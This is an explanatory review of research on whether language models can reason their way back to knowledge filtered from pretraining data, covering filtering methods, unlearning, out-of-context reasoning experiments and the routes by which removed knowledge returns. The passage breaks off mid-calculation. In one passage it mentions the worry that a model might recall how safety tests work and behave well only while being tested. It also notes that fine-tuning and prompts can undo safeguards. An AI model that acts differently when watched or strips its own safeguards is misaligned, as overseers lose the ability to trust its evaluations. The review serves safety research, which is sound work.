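# Will language models learn to reason their way back to knowledge filtered from their training data?

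## What filtering removes and what it would take to get it back

A large language model is a program that produces text, and it learns almost everything it knows about the world from the text its developer trains it on. Some of that text is dangerous. A virology paper, for instance, may contain details that would help someone build a biological weapon. In data filtering, developers remove such material before training so that the model never learns it. But people first worked out what is in those papers without reading it anywhere, and a model that reasons well enough might be able to do the same.

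### How knowledge gets into a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect and clean a huge body of text, called the corpus. Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from the corpus. A training program feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the model's weights to make the real word slightly more likely. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model. Roughly speaking, a language model knows that Paris is the capital of France if its weights favour "Paris" after "the capital of France is". Training produces such weights when the corpus mentions the fact often, without anyone entering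 it by hand.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, perhaps to make it answer questions helpfully. Fine-tuning adds comparatively little knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find this knowledge hard to remove afterwards.

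How well a model recalls a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training data. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) varied how often invented facts appeared in the corpora of small models (360 million parameters). Accuracy on questions about the facts climbed quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar pattern for real facts in a real corpus, where a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. So a filter probably doesn't have to catch every document, since a model may never learn a fact that survives in only three obscure places. That inference is less certain for big models, which learn more from each example. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether big models need more thorough filtering.

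### What a filter does, and what other safeguards do

The developer first picks a forget domain, the subject the filter is meant to remove. Everything else is the retain domain, which the filter should leave alone. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a fairly typical filter for risky biology. It searched each document for terms from a blocklist and, in its fuller version, sent any document with two or more of them to a small classifier. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. They express the effect as a compute slowdown, meaning how many times more training computation a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one on the forget domain. With medicine as the forget domain, the slowdown for their largest models was about 7,000-fold.

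Developers also use the term "safety filtering" for filters with other aims. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves detectors tailored to individual harms for future training runs. We can't learn from a filter of that kind whether a model can stay ignorant of a science.

Other safeguards act later, on a model that already has the knowledge. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and a cleverly worded prompt can sometimes bring it out. Input and output filters are separate programs that block harmful questions and answers. They do little for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and modify, because the person running it can switch them off. Unlearning changes the trained model so that it no longer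 shows knowledge it has acquired, but modest amounts of further fine-tuning have often undone it. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account by EleutherAI, the research group that co-led the work, argues for filtering on the grounds that even a model stripped of every refusal is unlikely to help much with something it knows nothing about.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) compares filtering to perfect unlearning, because no unlearning method can remove knowledge more completely than never training on it. The paper then argues that even this isn't enough. Suppose a model has learned that something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped thing that gallops is a zebra. If a developer deletes the concept of a tiger, "big", "striped" and "cat" all remain because they also describe other animals, and anyone can use them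 to reconstruct the concept.

### Five ways back

Missing knowledge can return to a filtered model by at least five routes.

1. The filter missed some documents. Web text comes in a great many languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context, so mistakes are certain.
2. Someone supplies the text when using the model, either by pasting it into the prompt or by giving the model a search tool.
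3. Someone fine-tunes the model on the material that the filter took out.
4. The model infers the knowledge during training from hints in many documents, each of them harmless. This is a form of out-of-context reasoning: drawing a conclusion from facts learned in training, without those facts appearing in the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model that saw only the distances from an unnamed city to other cities could say that the city was Paris.
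5. The model reasons its way to the knowledge when a user asks for it, usually in a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer.

Re-derivation means working out a missing piece of knowledge by reasoning from what remains. Only inference from scattered hints and reasoning at the time of use fit that definition. Missed documents, supplied text and fine-tuning may well matter more to somebody trying to misuse a model today, but in those cases the model only has to use text that already contains the knowledge.

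Documents that slip through the filter also make experiments hard to interpret. If a filtered model correctly answers a question about its forget domain, it may have worked the answer out or seen it in one of those documents. Historical language models, which learn only from texts written before a chosen date, have the same problem. If such a model describes a later discovery, it may have reasoned its way there, or it may have read about it in a modern preface scanned with an old book. Knowledge that gets through despite the filter or cutoff date is called leakage, and an experimenter has to rule it out before crediting the model with reasoning. The prompt can also help the model if the question contains part of the answer, and fine-tuning can supply the missing knowledge if its texts came from an unfiltered model.

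A broad filter may remove the premises along with the conclusion. A model's failure to recover the conclusion is then weak evidence that it reasons poorly.

### Derivable, checkable and contingent knowledge

How much reasoning can restore depends on what the filter removed. Take the statement that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². For *n* = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Delete every sentence in the corpus that says so, and a competent reasoner can still prove it in a couple of lines. The difference between two neighbouring squares is

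*n*² − (*n* − 1)² = 2*n* − 1,

which is the *n*th odd number. Add these differences up from 1 to *n* and all the squares in between cancel, leaving *n*². Nothing in the proof goes beyond school algebra, so a filter that really wanted the theorem gone would have to take school algebra with it. This is derivable knowledge: it follows from other things the model knows.

Recovering filtered knowledge by reasoning seems odd from the standpoint of information theory, in which processing data by fixed rules can't add information. Yet mathematicians learn something when they prove a theorem from axioms. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this paradox, which disappears once we account for the limited computing power of real observers. The axioms already imply the theorem, but deriving it takes computation, and a filter that deletes the theorem but leaves the axioms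 removes only the result of that computation.

Everyday facts can be derivable as well. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented family in which Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If we erase that fact but keep the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, the erased fact still follows under the paper's rule, which ignores stepchildren. The paper defines the deductive closure of a set of facts as everything that the available rules can derive from them. In its strict sense, a deletion works only if the deleted fact lies outside the closure of the remaining facts.

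Meeting that standard can damage other knowledge. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried it on relations between Harry Potter characters, such as Ron and Ginny Weasley being siblings, which follows from their having the same parents. With one unlearning method on the model Gemma 4, erasing the supporting facts too raised a forgetting score from 0.39 to nearly 1, but the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same fell from 93% to 20%. Erasing only a small, chosen set of supporting facts kept that share at 84%, with a forgetting score of 0.58. The damage varied a lot between models and methods. Both studies concern unlearning and measure whether the supporting facts survive. They don't test whether the model puts those facts together, so they show only that the deduction is available.

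At the other extreme is a random six-digit serial number. If every copy is deleted, a million equally likely candidates remain. Nothing else in the corpus bears on the answer, so reasoning can't beat one chance in a million. The missing information is log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, which takes very little space to store. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so the number would fill about six parameters out of billions. Knowledge like this is contingent, meaning that neither reasoning nor computation can settle it, because it depends on observation, experiment or somebody's arbitrary choice.

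Birthdays are another case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading open model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier made a similar distinction between arbitrary facts and systematic ones such as arithmetic.

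Reasoning can often narrow down a missing fact without fully recovering it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. Common sense narrows it to perhaps 500 candidates, but picking the right one takes about 9 more bits of information, which reasoning can't supply. Li also tested 100 open-weight models with known release dates on obscure facts of this sort. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though reasoning ability per parameter had risen fast in that time.

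Li had removed every question that a rule could answer, so the flat line shows that better reasoning doesn't replace stored knowledge of arbitrary facts. It leaves open how much of any forget domain consists of such facts.

Guessing can recover the serial number if there is a way to test each guess. Suppose a file holds a scrambled version of the number, made with a public formula that is easy to run forwards and very hard to run backwards. A program can scramble candidates one by one and compare each result with the file. It will find the number after half a million tries on average, which takes a computer well under a second. This makes the number checkable knowledge, which one can find by proposing candidates and testing each by computation. Faster computer programs are also checkable knowledge, since one can write a candidate and time it. But every extra bit doubles the search, and no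 computer will ever get through the candidates for a random 128-bit key. Good reasoning helps recover checkable knowledge by reducing the number of candidates to test.

Practical know-how usually combines facts that can be derived from general principles with facts that have to be found by trial. General biology and chemistry are enough to work out that yeast gives off gas and the gas raises the dough, but bakers learned by trial and error how long a given flour needs in a given oven. A model that was never given the baking time could explain bread very well and still get the time wrong, although a user with an oven could find it by experiment.

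### Whether models will reason that well, and whether it would be enough

Language models that reason as well as the people who made the original discoveries won't necessarily recover what a filter removed. They can't work out the deleted serial number however well they reason, and they need only mediocre reasoning to prove the theorem about odd numbers. So even if we could forecast how well models will reason, we couldn't predict from that alone how long a filter will last. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that a filter let through.

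To reason as well as a discoverer, a model needs both deduction and abduction. Abduction means inventing a hypothesis that would explain an observation, as when a gardener finds chewed lettuce in the morning and suspects slugs. If the filter removed the reports of an observation, the model can't form a hypothesis to explain it.

People often put the question about reasoning in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI). For re-derivation, the relevant meaning is a system that reasons at least as well as people across nearly all intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several other definitions, including one in OpenAI's charter based on economic impact and an older one that requires a system to do most human professions as well as a typical human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated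 adult across ten cognitive domains, and scores GPT-5 at 57%. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition, and reports speculation, including from Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI.

A system could match a typical professional or a well-educated adult and still recover little filtered knowledge, because such people could not rebuild much of virology from a library with the virology removed. Matching the best researchers is much harder, and even they got their contingent knowledge with instruments and experiments, which a model working from its weights alone does not have.

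## 2019 to 2025: models that inferred facts from scattered hints

### GPT-2's French

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI trained a language model called GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages, after removing pages that weren't in English. The model still learned some French. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that it scored 5 when translating from English into French and 11.5 when translating from French into English. These are BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. GPT-2's scores were low. The best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5 from French into English. Still, the developers were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all.

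A language detector found 10 megabytes of French in GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text. That is one part in 4,000, but roughly as much text as fifteen novels. Some of it was in English pages whose writers had quoted a French phrase and translated it. One wrote "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and explained in brackets that this meant "I'm not a fool". A filter that judges whole pages lets such a page through because nearly all of it is English.

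This was leakage, and the model didn't have to work out any French for itself. Most French vocabulary can't be worked out from English. An English speaker can guess that "parfum" means perfume, but nothing in English implies that "côté" means side, so a model can only learn that from text containing French. The prompts also supplied a little French, since each began with a few translated sentence pairs to show the model what to do. Token-level filters like Rathi and Radford's can remove fragments of French from a page and keep the rest.

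### Acting on facts from training

To tell reasoning from leakage, an experimenter needs facts that no web page contains, and the easiest way to get them is to make them up. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers every question in German, and Aardvark, which responds to a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of their replies, and then asked it to reply as Pangolin to ordinary English questions. To pass, the model had to answer in German without a chain of thought or any mention of German in the prompt.

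This was an early test of out-of-context reasoning, prompted by a worry about safety testing rather than about filtering. The worry was that a model might recall from its training data how safety tests work, and behave well only while being tested.

Berglund and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on 300 copies of each description. It got at most 6% of the answers right, compared with 2% before training, a difference they attributed to noise. When they used 300 differently worded versions instead, accuracy rose to 17%. In a harder variant, the prompt gave only the name of the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine two training texts, one about the company releasing Pangolin and another about Pangolin answering in German. The best model got 9% right. Larger models did better in both variants.

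Another of their experiments resembled a small test of filtering. They trained two copies of a small model, LLaMA-7B, on the chatbot descriptions, but left every description of Pangolin out of the second copy's texts. Then they trained both copies by trial and error to write film reviews, with a reward of up to 1 for a positive tone and a hidden bonus of 10 for writing in German. After 500 steps the first copy wrote in German 88% of the time, while the second never found the bonus. The bonus was checkable knowledge, since a single reply in German would have revealed it, but nothing led the model to try German and it apparently never did.

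In all of these experiments, some training text explicitly stated that Pangolin answers in German. The model had to recall that fact and act on it, which is much easier than inferring a fact that no text states.

### Inferring a fact that no text states

In 2024, *Connecting the Dots* took up the harder problem of whether a model could recover a fact that had been filtered from its training data. The model would have to use the implicit evidence that remained, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, without writing out any reasoning.

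The experiments used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous fact. In each of five tasks, the fine-tuning texts contained indirect evidence about a hidden fact, and the test questions covered that fact or its consequences.

| Task | What was hidden | What one training text contained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | "City 50337" is Paris | Its distance or compass direction from a known city | GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time |
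| Coins | How often a coin lands heads | The outcome of one flip | Low accuracy on the exact figure, but above the baseline |
| Functions | A function with a meaningless name adds 14 | Usually one input and its output | GPT-3.5 could write out most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of Functions | Which two of five functions were in use, with no names given | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two | Poor, but above the baseline |
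| Parity Learning | Whether each of eight variables is 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of four to six of them is odd or even | GPT-3.5 gave the right value 80% probability, where guessing gives 50% |

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all five tasks and GPT-4 on every task except Functions, which would have cost too much. They also repeated Parity Learning on the open-weight model Llama 3 and got similar results.

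A model asked to name an unknown city may answer Paris just because Paris is famous, so a high score alone doesn't show that it inferred the answer. The model before fine-tuning isn't always a useful baseline, because it often refuses to answer such questions and so scores artificially low. For most open questions, the experimenters therefore measured how often the fine-tuned model gave one label's correct answer when asked about other labels. Locations had five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos). GPT-3.5 was right 56% of the time, compared with the 20% expected of a model that had learned the five names but not which label went with which city.

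The model could also use what it had inferred. The training texts never mentioned food or France, but the model put 57% probability on the right answer to a multiple-choice question about a common food in City 50337. The wrong answers were dishes from neighbouring countries.

### Finding Paris on paper and in training

A person could solve a puzzle like this with school geometry. Suppose the hidden city is 344 km from London, 1,050 km from Madrid and 880 km from Berlin. Treat the map as flat, put London at the origin, and put Madrid 1,264 km away along the *x*-axis. The first two distances give

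*x*² + *y*² = 344²

(*x* − 1,264)² + *y*² = 1,050².

Subtract the second equation from the first and *y* drops out:

2,528*x* = 1,264² + 344² − 1,050²,

so *x* is about 243. Putting that back into the first equation gives *y*² = 344² − 243², so *y* is about 244 or −244. Two distances therefore leave two candidates. Both lie 243 km from London along the line to Madrid and then 244 km off to one side. The eastern one is Paris. The western one is in the English Channel, about 55 km south of Plymouth. Paris is about 880 km from Berlin and the spot in the Channel about 1,260 km, so the third distance selects Paris.

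GPT-3.5 had harder data than this. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so London, Madrid and Berlin could not be hints for Paris, and each distance contained a random error of up to 200 km. With errors that large, Rouen and Orléans would also fit the three distances above. But the model had 5,045 training texts for each hidden city.

The model also never visibly did the calculation. Each training text gave a single distance or direction, and training adjusted the weights to make the right answer to that one question more likely. An adjustment that helped only with the distance to Sydney would leave the other answers no better, but making "City 50337" work like "Paris" would improve them all together, because the model had already learned roughly how far Paris is from everywhere else. If this account is right, the inference happened during training, before anyone asked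 what City 50337 was.

The experimenters put up to 200 of the texts into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been trained on them, and had it answer without a chain of thought. In the Locations task, it did no better than its baseline. So the fine-tuned model probably wasn't recalling the distances and working out the city from them when it was asked.

The label was contingent, since the experimenters picked the number 50337 at random. But each distance left in the texts carried a little information about the answer, and enough of them together made it derivable. A filter that removes only explicit statements can likewise leave contingent facts derivable from the remaining text.

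### Where the inference broke down

GPT-3.5 favored famous cities when inferring a hidden city from its distances to others, although fame is irrelevant to that calculation. When the hidden city was Ankara, it answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities, so the experimenters settled on very well-known places. This bias is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to recover filtered knowledge this way, because a filtered fact is by design one the model has hardly read about.

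The models were also imprecise. GPT-3.5 could define the function *x* − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define *x* + 5. Its wrong answers were often *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3, so it seems to have learned that the function adds some small number without being able to identify which. In the Coins task, even an ideal statistician would need at least 122 flips to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% reliability. The models all favored the answer 80%, whichever coin they had trained on, though those trained on the 80% coin favored it more strongly. A rough idea of what is missing might be enough to answer a quiz question, but a laboratory procedure may depend on the exact quantity.

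GPT-3.5 also did badly at combining inferences. *Connecting the Dots* tested whether it could apply one inferred function to the output of another, or add two of them together. Even after training on combinations of other functions, the model beat the baseline by only 6% when applying one function to another's output and 20% when adding them. This is probably the most relevant of the failures, because rebuilding a missing science would take more than one inference.

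GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models. On three of the four, it was no better at predicting the training data, so the gain seems to come from better inference. The paper is cautious about inferring a trend from two models whose design OpenAI hadn't published. According to the paper, models of that generation were also unlikely to show the ability where it would matter for safety, because such cases would need much more complex reasoning.

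### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

A year later, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gave some direct support to the guess that fine-tuning ties a new label to an old concept. The researchers repeated the Locations and Functions tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a newer open-weight model, and looked at what had changed inside it. They fine-tuned it with a method that takes little compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. As a model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. The add-on alters these activations, and could in principle alter them differently for every input.

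The add-on mostly pushed the activations along nearly the same line whatever the text was, even for an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Researchers call a fixed push of this kind a steering vector. Wang and colleagues then discarded the add-on and trained a single steering vector from scratch, applied only where the code name appeared, and this also produced out-of-context reasoning. They hypothesize that the model already has an internal representation of the hidden concept, connected to the rest of its knowledge about that concept, and that fine-tuning just switches that representation on.

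Some of their results fit this explanation less neatly. The learned vector was usually very different from the difference between the model's activations for "City 12345" and "London", which it should resemble if training simply swapped one name for the other. Repeated training runs also found different vectors for the same function. When they fine-tuned all the model's layers, the model showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on Locations or Functions, and they recovered it only by restricting the add-on to one well-chosen layer.

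In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues restricted training even further. They taught a model relations such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c* by adjusting only its internal representations of the new symbols, then tested it on conclusions such as *a* < *c*. Because the rest of the model was unchanged, any ability to draw the conclusion had to come from what the model could already do.

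Other surprising results from 2025 seem to show the same effect. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes several of them, including a model that learned to give 19th-century bird names and then behaved as if it lived in that century. The model had already learned about the 19th century, so the bird names only had to indicate the period.

Models can also draw false inferences. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied five models and traced both correct and made-up inferences from new facts to a single mechanism, which associates concepts whether or not one follows from the other. A user who gets a missing fact out of a model this way would therefore still have to check whether it is true.

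The steering-vector explanation is fairly reassuring about filtering. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on many texts about Paris before it encountered City 50337. A model whose corpus contained nothing about Paris would have no concept of Paris to activate, and would need to build one from the hints.

### Out-of-context abduction

The city task requires a model to find a pattern behind many observations. Scientific discovery also requires abduction, which some critics think language models cannot do at all. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a modest form of it by reversing the chatbot experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots: Pangolin, which answers in German; Albatross, which answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed each model a conversation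 in which its own earlier replies followed one of these patterns, and asked the model for its name.

After at least one German reply, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. But it had already done so 49% of the time before seeing any replies, so the replies account for only part of that rate. It failed to identify Albatross and Axolotl, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to say Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed on all three.

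The models here chose among three explanations they had already read. That is abduction in Imran and colleagues' sense of selecting the best hypothesis, but a model recovering filtered knowledge may first have to invent the hypothesis.

In their second experiment, they trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a rising share of words beginning with vowels. A copy first trained on the chatbot descriptions reached a 50% share after four rounds, while a copy without that earlier training took all seven. So a description that survives a filter might speed up later fine-tuning on the removed skill, even if the description alone doesn't enable the model to use it. However, this was one behaviour in one model, and GPT-4o mini showed no such difference.

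### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, and no one seems to have repeated the same tasks with a 2026 model. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer by a co-author of both the chatbot and the city experiments, lists nothing later than 2025 under inductive reasoning.

Better evidence exists on a related ability, answering multi-step questions without writing out the steps. For example, a model might be asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and told to answer immediately. It has to find the year (1989) and then the winner (Camilo José Cela) without writing anything down. Evans describes GPT-3 as much weaker at such questions than recent models. *Think Fast* (2026) measured how long people take to do tasks that models can do without a chain of thought. The leading models can now do tasks that take people minutes,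 and that length has doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown about eightfold in the three years after GPT-4 came out in 2023.

That large change makes the poor scores of 2023 and 2024 a weak guide to what current models can do. But answering the Taylor Swift question requires combining two facts the model has learned separately, which is different from noticing, during training, that thousands of separate texts all point to something none of them mentions. The two abilities may well improve together, but nobody appears to have shown that they do.

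### How far a filtered web corpus resembles these experiments

The experiments made inference easier than it would be from a filtered corpus. The 5,045 texts about each hidden city made up a fifth of the training texts in Locations. They would make up about 0.06% of a corpus the size of GPT-2's, and current corpora are far larger. Every hint also carried a label such as "City 50337", which marked the facts that belonged together. Hints about a filtered pathogen would be unlabelled and scattered through papers on other subjects. Mixture of Functions tested inference without such names, and models performed poorly even though the prompts still shared a recognisable format.

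Web text also contradicts itself, whereas the distances in Locations were all correct to within 200 km. This difference may matter less than it seems. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news sources, one of which was right 75% of the time. For new chatbots, the model followed that source in 92% of cases.

Other differences seem to make the experiments understate what models can infer. Fine-tuning is brief and narrow, whereas a pretraining corpus expresses the same fact in many ways, and the Pangolin experiment worked only with varied wording. *Connecting the Dots* leaves open whether the variety of a real corpus would, on balance, help inference or make the hints harder to pick out. The experiments also barred models from reasoning in writing, which a user trying to recover filtered knowledge would certainly allow.

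Probably the most important difference is that the hidden answer was nearly always something the model already knew. GPT-3.5 could also define functions such as *x* + 883, which it had presumably seldom seen, because it knew the parts, addition and 883. This suggests that a narrow filter, which removes one conclusion and leaves all the parts, is easier to undo than one that removes a whole field along with its concepts. After the broader filter, the model would know far fewer of the concepts needed to interpret the hints, and it would need a long series of inferences, each depending on the one before.

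Fine-tuning an ordinary model can't test what happens when a whole field is missing from its training data, because the model has already read about the field. Berglund and colleagues suggested training models from scratch to make such experiments more realistic. To test filtering this way, researchers would pretrain a model on a corpus with the field removed but the hints left in, then ask the model about the field.

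## 2025 and 2026: how well filtered models stay ignorant

Since August 2025, several research groups have pretrained language models on corpora with a whole subject removed, mainly to test whether the models stay ignorant when someone tries to restore the knowledge. None of the groups asked the models to work out the missing subject themselves, but the results give some idea of how much the models would have to work out and what they would start from.

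### Removing risky biology

*Deep Ignorance* is the largest of these experiments with a published model size. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were web text, and the last 50 billion included more specialist and instructional material. One model trained on the full corpus, and the others trained on filtered versions, with a little text repeated so that the totals matched.

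To build the blocklist, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. About 92% of the web documents had too few of these terms to be flagged and went into the corpus. The strong filter deleted the other 8.42%. The weak filter treated web text the same way, but in the last 50 billion tokens it sent flagged documents to a classifier, which kept those on ordinary biology. That lowered the share removed from this part of the corpus from 9.36% to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

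To test what the models didn't know, the researchers started from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by experts about facts that relate to weapons work but aren't dangerous in themselves. A model can beat the 25% expected from blind guessing without knowing these facts, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. So the researchers dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a fill-in version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. For each question there, they calculated how likely the model was to continue with each answer and counted the most likely one as its choice.

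On the fill-in questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice they did worse than the unfiltered model, though some safeguards added after training pushed the score lower still. The fill-in result is probably the better guide, because those questions give a model no options to eliminate. Scores on subjects other than biology hardly changed. However, the unfiltered model's knowledge of biology was also limited. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments.

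In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported a smaller effect at the AI company Anthropic. They removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33,

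or a third of what the model knew beyond chance. Its scores on harmless science, general knowledge and code did not fall significantly.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can mislead. They compared classifiers on documents written by a language model, and the best one needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus. When they used it to double-check documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute, the resulting filter slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions. Real web pages probably differ too much from the test documents. A developer therefore can't be sure what a filter achieves without training a model on the filtered text and testing it.

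### Fine-tuning and text in the prompt

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on the forget domain, so O'Brien and colleagues did this to their filtered models, using about 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted far better than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It wore off even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not change what the filtered models knew about the forget domain.

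O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps a lot, because someone who can run 100 can run thousands more with little extra effort. They suspect that getting good text to train on is harder, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. If they are right, a filter is most useful for knowledge that few people could write down for the model.

Filtering was much less effective when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt. O'Brien has since warned that companies may be treating filtering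 as a robust solution for open-weight models when it is not one.

A person who already has the paper can read it, so a model that answers questions about it may not add much danger. The finding matters more for re-derivation, because when a model writes out a chain of thought, each conclusion becomes part of the text it works from, just as the abstract did. So if a filtered model worked out one missing step correctly, the filter would presumably not stop it from building on that step.

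### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has worked less well against bad behaviour. Two earlier groups removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from training corpora, then trained their models to refuse harmful requests. Both found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in some way, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. A model needs no special information to insult someone, so it can do so without having seen many insults, and it may need to have seen some to recognise what to avoid. By contrast, scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so removing that part removes the knowledge.

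This explanation is a hypothesis, but other evidence fits it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of a model's corpus one token at a time, then trained the model to refuse medical questions. It refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, and was no more likely to refuse ordinary requests. They suggest that such a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a passage of familiar words is toxic.

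The ability to reason is more like a propensity in this respect. A model presumably learns it from text of every kind, including mathematics, computer programs and arguments about football, so no filter aimed at a dangerous subject could remove it.

### Filtering single tokens

GPT-2 had accidentally learned some French, which was one reason Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They aimed to remove medical knowledge and keep knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

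A token filter has to judge words by their context, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. Labelling enough text by hand was impractical, so Rathi and Radford used an existing language model to produce the labels. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. About 600 of them responded to medical content. The researchers labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

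They tried two ways of filtering the tokens it flagged. Loss masking leaves the medical words in the text but never trains the model to predict them. This keeps sentences intact, but the model might still learn some medicine from how those words relate to the text around them. Removal replaces each medical word with a placeholder. Removal was harder to reverse than loss masking. Bringing the largest model back to the unfiltered model's level on medical text took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after removal as after RMU, a leading unlearning method. It took three times as much after loss masking and one and a half times as much after filtering whole documents.

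The token-filtered models scored close to chance on questions from American and Indian medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other subjects. When they answered everyday health questions in their own words, another language model judged their answers correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Some answers were fluent but false, and others became incoherent, such as one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria".

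### The compute slowdown

Exam scores are too coarse to compare models of very different sizes, so Rathi and Radford relied mainly on loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged over some body of text, and it falls as training continues. Suppose a filtered model trained with *C* operations reaches a certain loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model needs only *C*′ operations to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is then

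*C* / *C*′.

The largest model shows what this means in practice. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, and models trained at the usual compute-efficient ratio get about 20 tokens per parameter. For 1.8 billion parameters,

*C* ≈ 6 × (1.8 × 10⁹) × (20 × 1.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ operations.

Dividing by the token filter's slowdown of about 7,000 gives

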